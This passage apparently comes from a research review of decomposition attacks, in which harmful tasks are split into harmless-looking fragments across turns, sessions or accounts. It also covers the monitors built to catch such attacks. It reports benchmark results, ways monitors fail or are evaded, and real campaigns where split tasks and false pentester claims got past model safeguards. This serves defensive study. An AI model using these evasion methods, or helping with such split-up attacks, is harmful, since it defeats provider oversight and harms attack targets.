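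DecompBench also differs from BSD, where the attacker collects the answers and the sessions have no effect on each other. In DecompBench, one session changes a file or database that a later session uses, so the sessions form something like the chains in McLean's theory. A company that watched its own systems could therefore see the harm develop even if the model's provider saw only separate requests.

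### Missing context or poor judgment

A low refusal rate for fragments doesn't show whether a better check that also saw one request at a time could have refused them. DecompBench offers some evidence that such a check couldn't have refused most of them. The researchers gave all 1,522 fragments, one at a time, to three guard models that had not been used to make them. Each model labelled about 97 percent of the fragments harmless, and a human who read a sample of 150 agreed with at least 94 percent of the labels. If each fragment had an independent 3 percent chance of being flagged, a check would catch about 17 percent of six-fragment tasks (1 − 0.97⁶ ≈ 0.17).

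Even so, a fragment can look harmless because someone worded it that way. The model that divided DecompBench's tasks was told to keep harmful intent out of each request, and the benchmark doesn't separate the effect of splitting a task from the effect of concealing its purpose. An agent that examined the files it was working on might sometimes have found a reason to stop that wasn't in the request. Missing that reason would be an error of judgment, which Schneider's and Rudie and Wonham's results don't explain. BSD's fragments are mixed too, because the strong models refused some of them.

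Another test gives a guard model the missing context to see whether it does better. In *AgentHazard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) did this with 2,653 harmful tasks for agents that operate computers. They showed four guard models only the first step of each task, then the first two, and so on up to the complete list.

| Guard model | Flagged from the first step | Flagged from all steps |
|---|---|---|
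| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 4.1% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 2.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 1.4% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.9% | 16.2% |

More context helped, but the best guard model still missed 73 percent of the tasks when it saw every step, so missing context can't explain those failures. Making the model larger didn't help, since the three sizes of Qwen3Guard did almost equally well with all the steps. Feng and colleagues suspect that the models' training data explains the missed tasks. They report no results for harmless tasks of the same length, so some of the improvement from added context may come from a tendency to flag longer texts.

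Some of the first steps may also have warranted scrutiny. In three agent systems running the same model, a judge that was given the harmful objective rated 23 to 34 percent of runs as harmful after one step. The comparison is unfair to guardrails, which aren't given the objective. But the judge also had access to the agent's actions, while the guard models were given only descriptions of the steps. A guardrail that checked actions might catch some of these cases without access to more steps.

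Models also vary widely in how well they handle divided requests. *Structural Safety Generalisation in Agentic AI Setups* tested five models on harmful queries split across several files, sometimes with sub-agents reading the files for the main agent. DeepSeek V3.2 did badly in one of the arrangements with sub-agents. Gemma 4 was more vulnerable when a single agent read everything, and gave almost no harmful help when sub-agents did the reading. Qwen3.6-Plus remained robust in all eleven conditions. In these tests the parts came together within one agent system, so a model had some chance of recognising the whole request. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* instead uses a separate monitor to do this, which judges each new request together with the earlier ones.

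## Experiments on monitors that read a whole conversation

If all the fragments of a task are in one conversation, a monitor that reads the whole conversation can miss the task only by misjudging what it reads. Comparing it with a monitor that reads one message at a time shows how much the extra context helps detection.

### Judging again after every request

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* tested a monitor that reads the whole conversation on DecomposedHarm, a dataset of 4,634 tasks for AI agents, image generators and question-answering models. Each task has a version divided into harmless-looking subtasks. Attacks using the divided versions succeeded against GPT-4o 87 percent of the time on average.

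The monitor is a language model. After each new request, it estimates the probability that the user's requests so far serve a harmful goal, and it stops the conversation if the estimate passes a threshold. A small model with a carefully written prompt achieved a "defense success rate" of 93 percent, better than Llama Guard 4 and the reasoning model o3-mini. It also cut costs by 90 percent and delay by 50 percent. The paper concludes that guarding against such attacks is "surprisingly easy".

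Pramod and colleagues count a flag as a success if it comes at or before the request that makes the harmful goal achievable, even at the very first request. They count a later flag as a miss. The 93 percent therefore measures how often the monitor flagged a conversation in time, but not whether the conversation up to that point justified the flag.

### What the wider view adds

Pramod and colleagues took 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks from DecomposedHarm, which contains only the users' requests, and turned them into full conversations with an agent. Gemma 4, an open-weight model, wrote the agent's messages and simulated the results of its tool calls. The benchmark has about 6,200 conversations. Some mix unrelated requests into the harmful tasks, some end with the agent refusing, and 2,828 concern prompt injection, in which a malicious instruction reaches the agent through something it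 reads, such as an email.

The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations, most of which score messages for suspicion from 1 to 10. They allowed each monitor to flag at most 10 percent of the harmless conversations. To calculate the AUC, they used each conversation's highest score. These are the results for split-up tasks with Gemma 4 as the monitor:

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Harmful conversations flagged |
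|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, with no other context | 0.90 | 78% |
| The overall intent of the whole conversation | 0.96 | 96% |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 0.95 | 94% |
| Suspicious quotations that another model call has picked out | 0.95 | 93% |

Reading the whole conversation reduced the share of missed attacks from 22 percent to between 4 and 7 percent. All nine models that ran both kinds of monitor had a higher AUC, by 0.03 to 0.09, when they judged overall intent than when they judged single messages.

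The results also support the claim that a small model is enough. A 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 had an AUC of 0.94 when it judged overall intent, compared with 0.97 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemma 4's AUC by only 0.01 to 0.04 while producing at least 49 times as much output, and it lowered Qwen3.6's AUC. Prompts with worked examples had done well in the DecomposedHarm study, but they were unusable on Gemma 4 because they led it to give the highest possible score to at least 10 percent of harmless conversations.

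A monitor that rereads the conversation so far after each new message will have read 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 messages by the end of a 30-message conversation, instead of 30. Providers can reduce the extra computation by storing and reusing earlier results.

A monitor with no context caught 78 percent of the attacks, even though a fragment is supposed to look harmless alone. One reason is that this monitor judged what the agent did, and the agent often did something plainly harmful along the way. In 312 of 512 conversations without mixed-in requests, the agent committed to a harmful act before it reached the final goal, so a check on that message alone could flag the attack.

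Gemma 4 was also given the harmful goal when it wrote the agent's messages, which may have made them more revealing. When the researchers had it rewrite those messages in 50 conversations without telling it the goal, the monitor of overall intent flagged 40 conversations instead of 42. But in 34 of those 40, the first flag was on a user message, and the user messages were identical in both versions. The test therefore provides little evidence about the monitor that sees only the agent's latest message, and seeing more of the conversation may help more against real fragments than the table suggests.

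Guard models also did fairly well. Llama Guard 4 flagged 83 percent of the harmful conversations that had no unrelated requests mixed in, and 89 percent when it was given the benchmark's own list of prohibited uses. In AgentHazard, the best guard model flagged only 27 percent of tasks, even when it was given every step. The tasks differ, and part of the gap may come from the threshold, because Pramod and colleagues made each guard as sensitive as the 10 percent allowance permitted.

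Anthropic tested whether context improves its classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by having people try to get past them. Cunningham and colleagues report 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older pair of classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 against the newer one, which judges each output in context. The newer classifier had about half as many vulnerabilities per query and used about 50 percent more computation. However, at the older pair's rate, 226,000 queries would have turned up only about four vulnerabilities, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

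### When a conversation becomes harmful

AUC does not measure when a monitor's score rises. A monitor whose score rises only after the agent has sent stolen data to the attacker can still have a perfect AUC. Pramod and colleagues therefore define a *harm window*, which opens when the agent first commits to an act that is harmful in itself and closes when the agent carries out the final goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window.

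For example, suppose a user gets an agent to steal money from a neighbour's bank account:

| Message | What the agent does | A first flag here is |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Looks up the neighbour's bank | early |
| 10 | Drafts a letter in the neighbour's name | early |
| 16 | Announces that it will send the letter to the bank | in the window |
| 24 | Announces that it will transfer the money | in the window |
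| 25 | Transfers the money | in the window |
| 27 | Reports that it has finished | late |

The window runs from message 16 to message 25. Message 10 falls outside it because the letter had not yet been sent and so had harmed no one. The window is ten messages long, the median for split-up tasks in the benchmark.

The monitors did much worse by this measure. Even at its best threshold, the monitor that scored quotations raised its first flag within the window in only 50 percent of harmful conversations. The figure was 43 percent for the monitor of the latest action, 33 percent for the monitor without context, and 17 percent for the monitor of overall intent, which had the highest AUC of the four.

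Those figures are optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same conversations that they used for the test. They also set thresholds on a separate group of harmless conversations, with these results:

| What the monitor judges | Early | In the window | Late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message, no context | 44% | 33% | 1% | 22% |
| Overall intent | 89% | 4% | 1% | 6% |
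| Latest action, with context | 74% | 21% | 1% | 4% |
| Picked-out quotations | 52% | 38% | 2% | 8% |

### Stopping too early

Almost all the badly timed flags were early, so the low timing scores mean that the monitors usually acted before the agent had committed to anything harmful, not that they let the harm happen. An early flag is still in time if the aim is only to prevent the harm. The monitor of the latest action stopped about 95 percent of the harmful tasks before the agent could complete them.

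Whether an early flag is a fault depends on what triggered it. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a forged document or looking for someone's login details. Two were on acts that were already harmful, so in those cases the label was a little late. Only one was on a harmless step with nothing suspicious before it. Most of the early flags had some basis, though an honest user might do some of the same preparation, as when a company's security trainer drafts fake phishing emails.

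Some of the poor timing comes from how the benchmark scores flags. The monitor of overall intent also scores the user's messages, and it often flagged the request just before the agent's first harmful commitment. These flags got no credit because the window always opens on an agent's message. When the researchers counted only scores on the agent's messages, this monitor's best result rose from 17 to 41 percent. The point where each window opens is also uncertain. Claude Opus 5 labelled these points, and labels from another company's model matched in 27 of the 40 conversations it was given.

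Monitors can time their flags well when the misbehavior begins at a single step. In the prompt-injection conversations, the window is usually only two messages long, yet the monitor of the latest action flagged within it 95 percent of the time. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that abandon their assigned task at an identifiable step. A language model judge detected 95 percent of these runs, and flagged 89 percent of the detected ones within three steps of the violation. A split-up task builds up gradually, so there may be no single moment when a monitor should react.

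*StepShield* also describes a guardrail whose early flags were useless. The guardrail, which used 847 fixed patterns, detected 86 percent of the bad runs, but over three-quarters of its alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong. It also flagged 78 percent of the clean runs, so its early alerts were false alarms. An early flag is useful evidence only if the monitor seldom flags harmless conversations at the same stage.

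Two other tests suggest that recognising harm in advance is difficult. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can predict unethical behaviour before it happens. Even the models whose warnings were more reliable than chance missed over 25 percent of the unethical cases. *PsychoPass* (2026) compares successful and failed jailbreaks that develop over several turns. When the last two of six turns were removed, Llama Guard 4 did no better than chance at telling the successful jailbreaks from the failed ones.

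Early flags also waste effort if the agent was about to refuse. Pramod and colleagues made versions of the harmful conversations in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step. On most models, the monitor of the latest action flagged about 30 to 50 percent of them. The monitor of overall intent flagged at least 82 percent on nearly every model, and usually gave the refusal itself a score of 8 or more out of 10. It apparently counted a refusal that mentions fraud as further evidence of fraud.

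### Unrelated requests and long conversations

An attacker may scatter harmful requests among ordinary ones. The DecomposedHarm study calls its monitor "robust" even when many random tasks surround the harmful ones, but Pramod and colleagues cite the same study as showing that random tasks make recognition worse. Both descriptions can be true if the loss is small, as it was in Pramod and colleagues' own test. They put a harmless request into about half the gaps between harmful ones, which lengthened the average harmful conversation from 30 to 42 messages. With Gemma 4 as the monitor, the share of harmful conversations flagged fell by only 1 to 5 percentage points.

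Guardrails detect harmful content less reliably in much longer texts. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guardrails on a harmful passage placed among harmless extracts from Wikipedia. Average recall fell from 76 percent at 256 words to 25 percent at about 32,000. When the added text was copies of the harmful passage instead, recall fell only from 85 to 68 percent, so most of the loss came from dilution rather than length. The drop varied greatly between guardrails, with WildGuard's recall falling from 86 percent to almost zero and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's from 84 to 69 percent.

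The experiment shows that a guardrail can receive an entire text and still miss a harmful passage in it. It doesn't measure how well guardrails put fragments together, because each of these passages was harmful on its own. One of Chen and colleagues' remedies is to check the text in chunks, so that a harmful passage makes up more of the chunk that contains it. If a task has been split up, this could put its fragments into different chunks and recreate the partial view that reading the whole conversation was meant to avoid.

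### Test conditions that favour the monitors

The main set of split-up tasks has almost equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations. If a monitor flags 94 percent of the harmful conversations and 10 percent of the harmless ones, about 90 percent of its flags are correct. If only one conversation in a thousand were harmful, about 1 percent would be correct. AUC and recall don't depend on this proportion, but allowing a monitor to flag 10 percent of harmless conversations is generous. With a limit of 2 percent, at least two of the three main monitors had no usable threshold for split-up tasks on Gemma 4, because they gave too many harmless conversations the highest score. By comparison, Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's later production classifier flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic.

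The simulated tool results may also have helped the monitors. Gemma 4 had access to the goal when it generated them, so they could contain clues that real tools would not give. Such simulations can also look artificial. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a model that compared real and simulated agent runs picked the simulated run as the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would give, when the simulator had aids such as a database of past tool results. Pramod and colleagues simulated the tools in both harmful and harmless conversations, so the monitors could not tell them apart by an artificial style alone. The monitors might still do worse with real tools.

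The experiments also did not test the monitors against attackers who could respond freely to them. In one small test, a model reworded the agent's messages in recorded conversations to get them past a monitor, and succeeded with at most 2 of 40 split-up tasks. The model could change only those messages, whereas a real attacker could also change the user's requests and the agent's actions, or start a new session for each fragment.

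## Experiments that link sessions and accounts

If an attacker starts a new session for every fragment of a harmful task, a monitor that reads whole conversations receives only one fragment at a time. To assess the fragments together, it must first find them among everyone else's requests. In 2026 several groups tested ways of doing this on simulated traffic.

### Tasks spread over many accounts

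Brown and colleagues first measured what a standard monitor misses when it scores one session at a time. Their attacker was a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, which supervised several copies of GPT-5.2. Each copy worked in a fresh session, as if under a separate account, and received only part of the task. The tasks were hard exercises from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. gpt-oss-120b solved none of them alone, but solved 37 to 40 percent with GPT-5.2's help.

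The monitor, GPT-4.1-mini, had to distinguish cybersecurity tasks from ordinary software work. It caught nearly all the tasks whose fragments were all in one session, but only about 20 percent of those split across accounts. Attacks split across accounts also completed more than twice as many actions before the monitor detected them. On average, it caught single-session attacks while they were still gaining access to the target, whereas the split attacks could almost complete the exploit.

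Splitting may not explain all of this difference, because the supervisor also concealed the purpose of the subtasks. GPT-5.2's contribution also depended on the supervisor. GLM-5, a stronger model, solved 90 percent of the tasks alone and 90 to 100 percent with GPT-5.2's help, so an attacker with GLM-5 would gain little from the guarded model.

### A monitor that sorts traffic into clusters

Brown and colleagues then built a stateful monitor that works across accounts. Comparing each new request with every earlier session would be too slow for live traffic, so the monitor sorts sessions into clusters as they arrive:

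1. **Score.** GPT-4.1-mini reads the request and its session so far, and gives a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. **Embed.** An embedding model turns the same text into a vector (a list of numbers), with similar texts getting similar vectors.
3. **Assign.** The monitor compares the vector with the centre of each existing cluster. The request joins the nearest one, or starts a new cluster if none is similar enough.
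4. **Accumulate.** Each cluster keeps a list of its most suspicious entries, from any account, without duplicates.
5. **Escalate.** In rare cases a language model reads the current request together with the cluster's most suspicious entries, and decides whether to refuse.

The last step happens if the request itself scores just below the cutoff for refusal, or if the highest scores in its cluster add up to more than a threshold. Suppose the monitor refuses any request that scores above 0.8, and escalates when a cluster's top three scores total more than 1.5. Three sessions with scores of 0.6, 0.55 and 0.5 would each pass alone, but their total of 1.65 would trigger a review.

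The total only determines when the language model reads the entries. The model reads them together, so it can recognise a common goal that no single score reflects. But the second trigger also requires several entries above a minimum score. A task whose fragments all looked ordinary would therefore never reach the language model, much as it would escape the monitor in Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses that examined each user's worst thirty requests.

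The delay was close to that of the standard monitor for about 99 percent of requests. Only the rest had to wait for the language model's review.

Clustering also depends on the fragments having similar content. Brown and colleagues argue that the embedding can pick up subtle features that an attack's subtasks inherit from its objective. Liao and colleagues' retrieval model matches requests by purpose rather than content. It has only 22 million parameters but found related requests better than much larger general-purpose embedding models.

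### What clustering added

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues hid the attacks among harmless records of coding agents and web assistants. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Benign conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
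| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |

At the same false-positive rate, the clustering monitor caught about 11 percentage points more of the attacks than the standard monitor. Catching more attacks means refusing more benign conversations. With 100 benign conversations per harmful one, to catch 85 percent of attacks, the clustering monitor had to refuse 4.3 percent of benign conversations and the standard monitor 9 percent.

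The test used 50 attack tasks, so 11 points is only five or six attacks. The researchers repeated it with five samples of benign traffic, which reduces the uncertainty about false alarms but not the uncertainty from having so few attacks.

The standard monitor caught 55 to 75 percent of attacks here, compared with about 20 percent in the first experiment. Brown and colleagues do not explain the difference. The scoring rule may account for some of it, since an attack made of many requests gives a monitor many chances to refuse one. Whatever the cause, the 20 percent result does not apply to single-session monitoring in general.

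They also report that the clustering monitor detects attacks about 30 percent earlier. One measure, labelled TTD99, fell from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. If the label means the 99th percentile, the drop is weak evidence of faster detection. A missed attack counts at its full length, and both monitors missed far more than 1 percent of attacks, so the 99th percentile would probably be the length of a missed attack.

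A false-positive rate of 1.47 percent is also high for a large service. At this test's ratio of 100 benign conversations to each harmful one, 272 harmful conversations would come with 27,200 benign ones, and the monitor would refuse about 400 of those. A service with a million benign conversations a day would refuse 14,700 of them, and probably far fewer than one in a hundred of its conversations would be harmful. Pramod and colleagues point out that a provider can stop or escalate only a small fraction of benign traffic, so it should judge a monitor by how much the monitor catches at an acceptable false-positive rate.

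### Two months of deliberate attacks

Six people then spent two months trying to get past successive versions of the clustering monitor. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions, using 1,159 user IDs. They could see each request's suspicion score and cluster, which a real attacker normally could not.

Brown and colleagues found two main weaknesses. Parts of one attack could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. Ambiguous entries could also stay in a cluster's memory for too long, which caused false alarms. To address this, they compared each request with several related clusters, removed duplicates and showed the language model only the most suspicious entries. The results in the table come from this improved version.

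The monitor caught all 29 sessions in which someone split a task within one conversation, and 528 of the 644 (82 percent) in which someone tried to manipulate the monitor itself. When attacks were spread over accounts, it flagged requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. The same was true of ordinary jailbreaks, which surprised the researchers. People who try to jailbreak a model tend to reuse variants of the same attempt, even after they change accounts, so the monitor receives several versions of it. More text within a single conversation improved detection only up to a point.

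Brown and colleagues conclude that stateful monitoring "helps to catch but does not solve distributed cyber misuse". It works when the fragments leave enough repeated, related evidence to form a cluster and harmless traffic does not overwhelm that evidence. They acknowledge that someone who tries hard enough can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

### FragBench: near chance by design

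FragBench, the benchmark by Mehta and colleagues, uses a different method to link fragments. The researchers recreated 24 campaigns from published reports of cyber incidents. There was direct evidence that the attackers had used a language model in 13 of the campaigns and weaker evidence in five. In the other six, it was unconfirmed. The researchers turned each campaign into a series of 4 to 16 fragments, with 100 variations per campaign.

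The researchers report that a judge reading one fragment at a time does no better than chance on this data. That result follows from how they built the data. They kept a set of fragments only if the judge had accepted every one and the fragments together achieved the campaign's goal in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. This filtering removed everything the judge could detect, so the result doesn't show that the judge would be useless on unfiltered data.

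Before this selection, the judge accepted only about 60 percent of the fragments. A language model then revised the others until the figure was close to 100 percent. If each of ten fragments had an independent 60 percent chance of passing, all ten would pass only 0.6 percent of the time. So FragBench shows that an attacker who can test fragments against a judge can find ones that pass, but it doesn't measure how often a check on single requests misses a split-up task.

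The seven detectors in FragBench estimate whether each point in a graph belongs to an attack. Each point is one use of a tool by an agent, such as reading a file. A line joins two points if, for example, they come from the same session, follow one another or involve the same file or web address. Four of the detectors are neural networks designed for graphs, and the other three are standard classifiers that receive a summary of each point and its neighbours.

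Mehta and colleagues measure performance by F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Over all the campaigns together, the detectors' F1 scores ranged from 0.88 to 0.96, and the graph networks did best. When each campaign was tested separately against all the benign data, the best detector's F1 ranged from 0.06 to 0.81.

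The low scores come mainly from the rarity of attacks. This detector was about 95 percent accurate in every campaign, and since most events were benign, it must have wrongly flagged about 5 percent of the benign ones. These false alarms matter little when attacks are common, as in the combined test, where the published scores imply that at least a third of the events were malicious. But if one event in 1,000 is malicious and the detector catches it, it will also flag about 50 benign events, so only 2 percent of its flags will be correct and its F1 will be about 0.04.

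### Cues that real traffic might not contain

The combined F1 may be too high, because a detector could score well partly by telling real logs from invented ones. The malicious records came from agents that ran tools in the sandbox, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the benign logs in full and invented the tool results.

Mehta and colleagues knew of this risk. Their first benign sessions did not form chains, and detectors could separate them from the attacks almost trivially. The researchers then matched the number of fragments, the amount of text and some other properties, but acknowledge that other differences may remain.

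The attack fragments may also be easier to link than real ones. The researchers usually had each stage of a campaign write its results to a file that the next stage read, and this shared file joins the two stages in the graph. An attacker who copied the results to a home computer would not leave this link in the provider's records.

The detectors also had an advantage because variations of the same 24 campaigns appear in both the training and the test data. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a detector would recognise an unfamiliar campaign. All seven detectors also received information about neighbouring events, so we can't tell from the scores how much the links themselves contributed.

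### A model that reads the full log

Instead of linking sessions, a provider might give a language model all of them to read. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested this with a benchmark called CSTM-Bench. It has two sets of 54 scenarios, each about a company's AI agent with a written policy on what it may do. In each set, 26 scenarios contain an attack spread over several sessions, 14 contain only ordinary work, and 14 contain permitted work whose overall pattern resembles an attack.

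Azarafrooz compared three monitors that all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reach a verdict. The first judged each session separately and flagged a scenario if any session broke the policy. The second read every message from all sessions in order. The third read only the messages that a filter had stored in a memory that could hold up to 50 items.

In the first set of scenarios, the single-session monitor flagged at least one session of every attack. Azarafrooz made the second, "cross-session" set by having Claude Opus 4.7 revise those sessions until the monitor no longer flagged them or six attempts had failed. The benign scenarios stayed the same.

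| What the model reads | Attacks caught, first set | Attacks caught, cross-session set | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, attack-like work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| The full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| The 50-item memory | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The single-session monitor was bound to do worse on the second set, because the revisions were designed to defeat it. The monitor with the full log also lost almost half its recall, although the revisions were not designed to defeat that one. Even the longest log filled only about 15 percent of the model's context window. Harmless material apparently diluted the evidence, as it did when guardrails had to find one harmful passage in a long text.

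The full-log monitor also raised a false alarm in half the attack-like benign scenarios, so it did not simply flag too rarely. Pramod and colleagues cite a related result from 2026, in which an agent spread a hidden task over several proposed code changes. Only a monitor that tracked suspicion as it grew caught the task, and giving monitors more history was not enough.

### Where the 50-item memory helped

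The memory filter starts with examples of messages that fit the agent's policy. It measures how far each new message is from these examples and keeps the message if it is unusual enough. If the memory is full, the filter merges the two closest items. Claude then reads the remaining messages, starting with the most unusual.

The memory's limited size, which Azarafrooz credits, probably never mattered in the attack scenarios. None had more than 40 messages, so a memory with 50 places could have held every message in each scenario. Any benefit must have come from leaving out ordinary messages, putting the most unusual ones first, or the different instructions that Claude received with this monitor. Azarafrooz acknowledges that the experiment does not separate the effect of the instructions from that of the memory.

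In the results for individual scenarios, the single-session monitor flagged no sessions in 12 of the cross-session attacks and at least one session in the other 14.

| What the model reads | Caught of the 12 that no single session revealed | Caught of the 14 that a single session still revealed |
|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 0 | 14 |
| The full log | 5 | 8 |
| The 50-item memory | 6 | 13 |

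Access to several sessions helped with the first group, where the two monitors that had it caught seven of the 12 attacks between them. But the memory caught only one more of these than the full log. Almost all of its advantage came from the second group, where it kept the suspicious session from getting lost among harmless ones. The memory was better at preserving a warning sign that a narrow view could already detect than at showing that several innocent-looking sessions formed an attack.

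These numbers are small. In the cross-session set, the memory caught seven attacks that the full-log monitor missed, and the full-log monitor caught one that the memory missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 7 percent of the time. Claude models also served as both monitor and reviser, so the two roles may share blind spots that another company's models would not have. Azarafrooz asks readers to treat every figure as "directional", and did not try to optimise any monitor's instructions.

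### A list of what each user has obtained

A larger test with another company's model also found that linking sessions helps. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine models the parts of two harmful tasks, one about phishing and one about an incendiary weapon. They counted an attempt as successful if the answers supplied at least half of what the task needed. On average, 19 percent of attempts succeeded when all the parts were in one message, 26 percent when they were in successive turns of one session, and 37 percent when each part had its own session. However, two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, were not noticeably easier to misuse with separate sessions.

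They then compared three detectors, all using Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 336 scenarios. A detector that judged each session separately had a recall of 44.6 percent. One that kept the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's history reached 72.0 percent.

The third detector, Magnet, tracks which attack capabilities each user has obtained. Experts first list the capabilities that each kind of attack requires. After every session, a language model reads the assistant's outputs, not the user's requests, and marks which of the listed capabilities those outputs supplied. For example, if an attack requires four capabilities and a user obtains the first in one session and the third in a later one, the user's record changes from 0000 to 1000 and then to 1010. Magnet flags the user when the record contains a chosen share of the capabilities on an attack's list.

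Magnet had a recall of 75.0 percent. Its F1 of 84.0 percent implies a precision of about 95 percent, close to that of the other two detectors. Repeated or irrelevant messages cannot push anything out of an inventory, which gives it a practical advantage over a short memory. When Isak and Dressman added many copies of one session's messages, the memory's recall fell from 59 to 43 percent and Magnet's fell from 73 to 66 percent.

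This is close to the rule that no account should ever receive everything a harm requires, and it has the same limitations. Magnet can recognise only attacks whose parts someone has listed, and all the sessions had to share one user ID. Isak and Dressman leave the case of attackers with several accounts to future work.

### Honest users who need the same pieces

The data made detection somewhat easier for the monitors that did well in these experiments. Brown and colleagues' clustering depends on fragments that look slightly suspicious and resemble each other, and the 50-item memory kept messages that were unusual for the agent. The benign traffic also included few people with exactly the same needs as the attacker. Sun and colleagues designed a test without these advantages.

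Sun and colleagues used 91 programming tasks related to cyberattacks, which together need 365 separate functions. For each function they collected at least ten benign requests, 11,393 in all, and checked that the answers supplied the same working code as the attacker's fragment. They also varied which request's answer went to the attacker, so that no particular wording could reveal the attack. The attacker used a new account for every request.

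A monitor could block at most 1 percent of the matching honest requests and 0.5 percent of unrelated traffic. The researchers tested eight realistic monitors, including an adaptation of Brown and colleagues' clustering, along with some that had information no provider would have. These are the results when the attacker gets one attempt:

| Monitor | Attacks that succeed | Matching honest requests blocked |
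|---|---|---|
| Adapted clustering | 100% | 0% |
| Best realistic monitor within both limits | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Knows exactly what each request supplies, with one record per account | 100% | 0% |
| Knows exactly what each request supplies, with one record for everyone | 0% | 22.3% |
| Also knows who receives each answer | 0% | 0% |

The adapted clustering recognised the fragments' content well, scoring a request for one of the 365 functions above an unrelated request about 97 percent of the time. But honest users requested the same functions, so it couldn't block the attacker's requests without also blocking theirs, and at the permitted threshold it blocked nothing.

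The last three rows illustrate the argument about two worlds with identical traffic. Knowing exactly what each request supplies does not remove the need to know who receives the answers.

The clustering result does not directly repeat Brown and colleagues' experiment. Brown's monitor refused at least 1.47 percent of benign conversations in the results above, whereas Sun and colleagues set stricter limits and used harder benign requests. Sun and colleagues also found a flaw in their own data. Every matching benign request began with the same 162-character passage. The four monitors that used a language model as a judge, including the adapted clustering, read only the first 400 characters, so they often never reached the actual request. When the researchers removed the passage and scored the requests again, the monitors still could not distinguish the attacker's fragments from the honest ones.

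Attacks also succeeded much more often when more honest users had the same needs as the attacker. On a separate group of tasks, with one matching honest request for each of the attacker's, one monitor held the attacker's success to 40 percent on the first attempt. Success rose to 84 percent if the attacker could try each fragment up to five times. With about twelve matching honest requests for each of the attacker's, every monitor that stayed within the limits let at least 99 percent of attacks succeed on the first attempt.

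No public dataset shows how many honest users need the same pieces as an attacker, or who combines answers outside the service. Sun and colleagues therefore had to construct both kinds of data, so their figures show what can happen rather than how often it does. Brown and colleagues' benign traffic was mostly ordinary coding and web tasks, which are easier to tell from an attack. Real traffic probably falls between these two cases and may vary by type of harm.

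## Reports of real misuse

Researchers wrote the attacks in these experiments, and often the honest traffic too. Evidence about real attackers comes mostly from AI companies' reports on operations they have shut down and from security firms that find attackers' own records. FragBench also drew on the companies' reports. These sources show that real attackers split up tasks and spread work over several accounts, but they are much less clear about how much the splitting helped.

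### The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an operation that it attributes to GTG-1002, its name for a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used the coding agent Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, such as finding weaknesses, collecting passwords and sorting stolen data.

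The attackers' software divided each intrusion into technical tasks for separate Claude agents. Anthropic writes that each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The software also tracked progress and combined the results from several sessions.

But the attackers also falsely claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Anthropic's shorter announcement lists both the small tasks and the false claim as ways of getting past Claude's guardrails, while the full report calls this role-play "the key".

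Some of the tasks looked suspicious even in isolation. In one example, Claude spent several hours logging in to a database with stolen credentials, copying password data, creating an account for later access and picking out valuable information. A professional tester might do some of this with the owner's permission, so a monitor that saw only this task would have needed proof of permission more than it needed the other fragments. Nobody tested the same tasks without the false claim, or the undivided attack with it, so we can't tell how much the claim and the splitting each contributed.

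Anthropic says the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second. A single request can't reveal sustained activity, so Anthropic must have kept some record over time, though a simple count might have been enough. Its investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as they identified them. Anthropic doesn't explain how they connected the sessions or accounts.

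Brown and colleagues write that Anthropic identified the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. That may well describe the investigation, but Anthropic's account doesn't establish that it first detected the campaign this way. If it first noticed the volume of requests, a slower attacker might have escaped notice for longer.

### Refused directly, accepted in pieces

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One allows a rough comparison of direct and split requests. An Iranian developer used free accounts in 16 single-user organisations to build malware and phishing pages aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious direct requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the developer broke up the work and continued it in later, smaller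 sessions.

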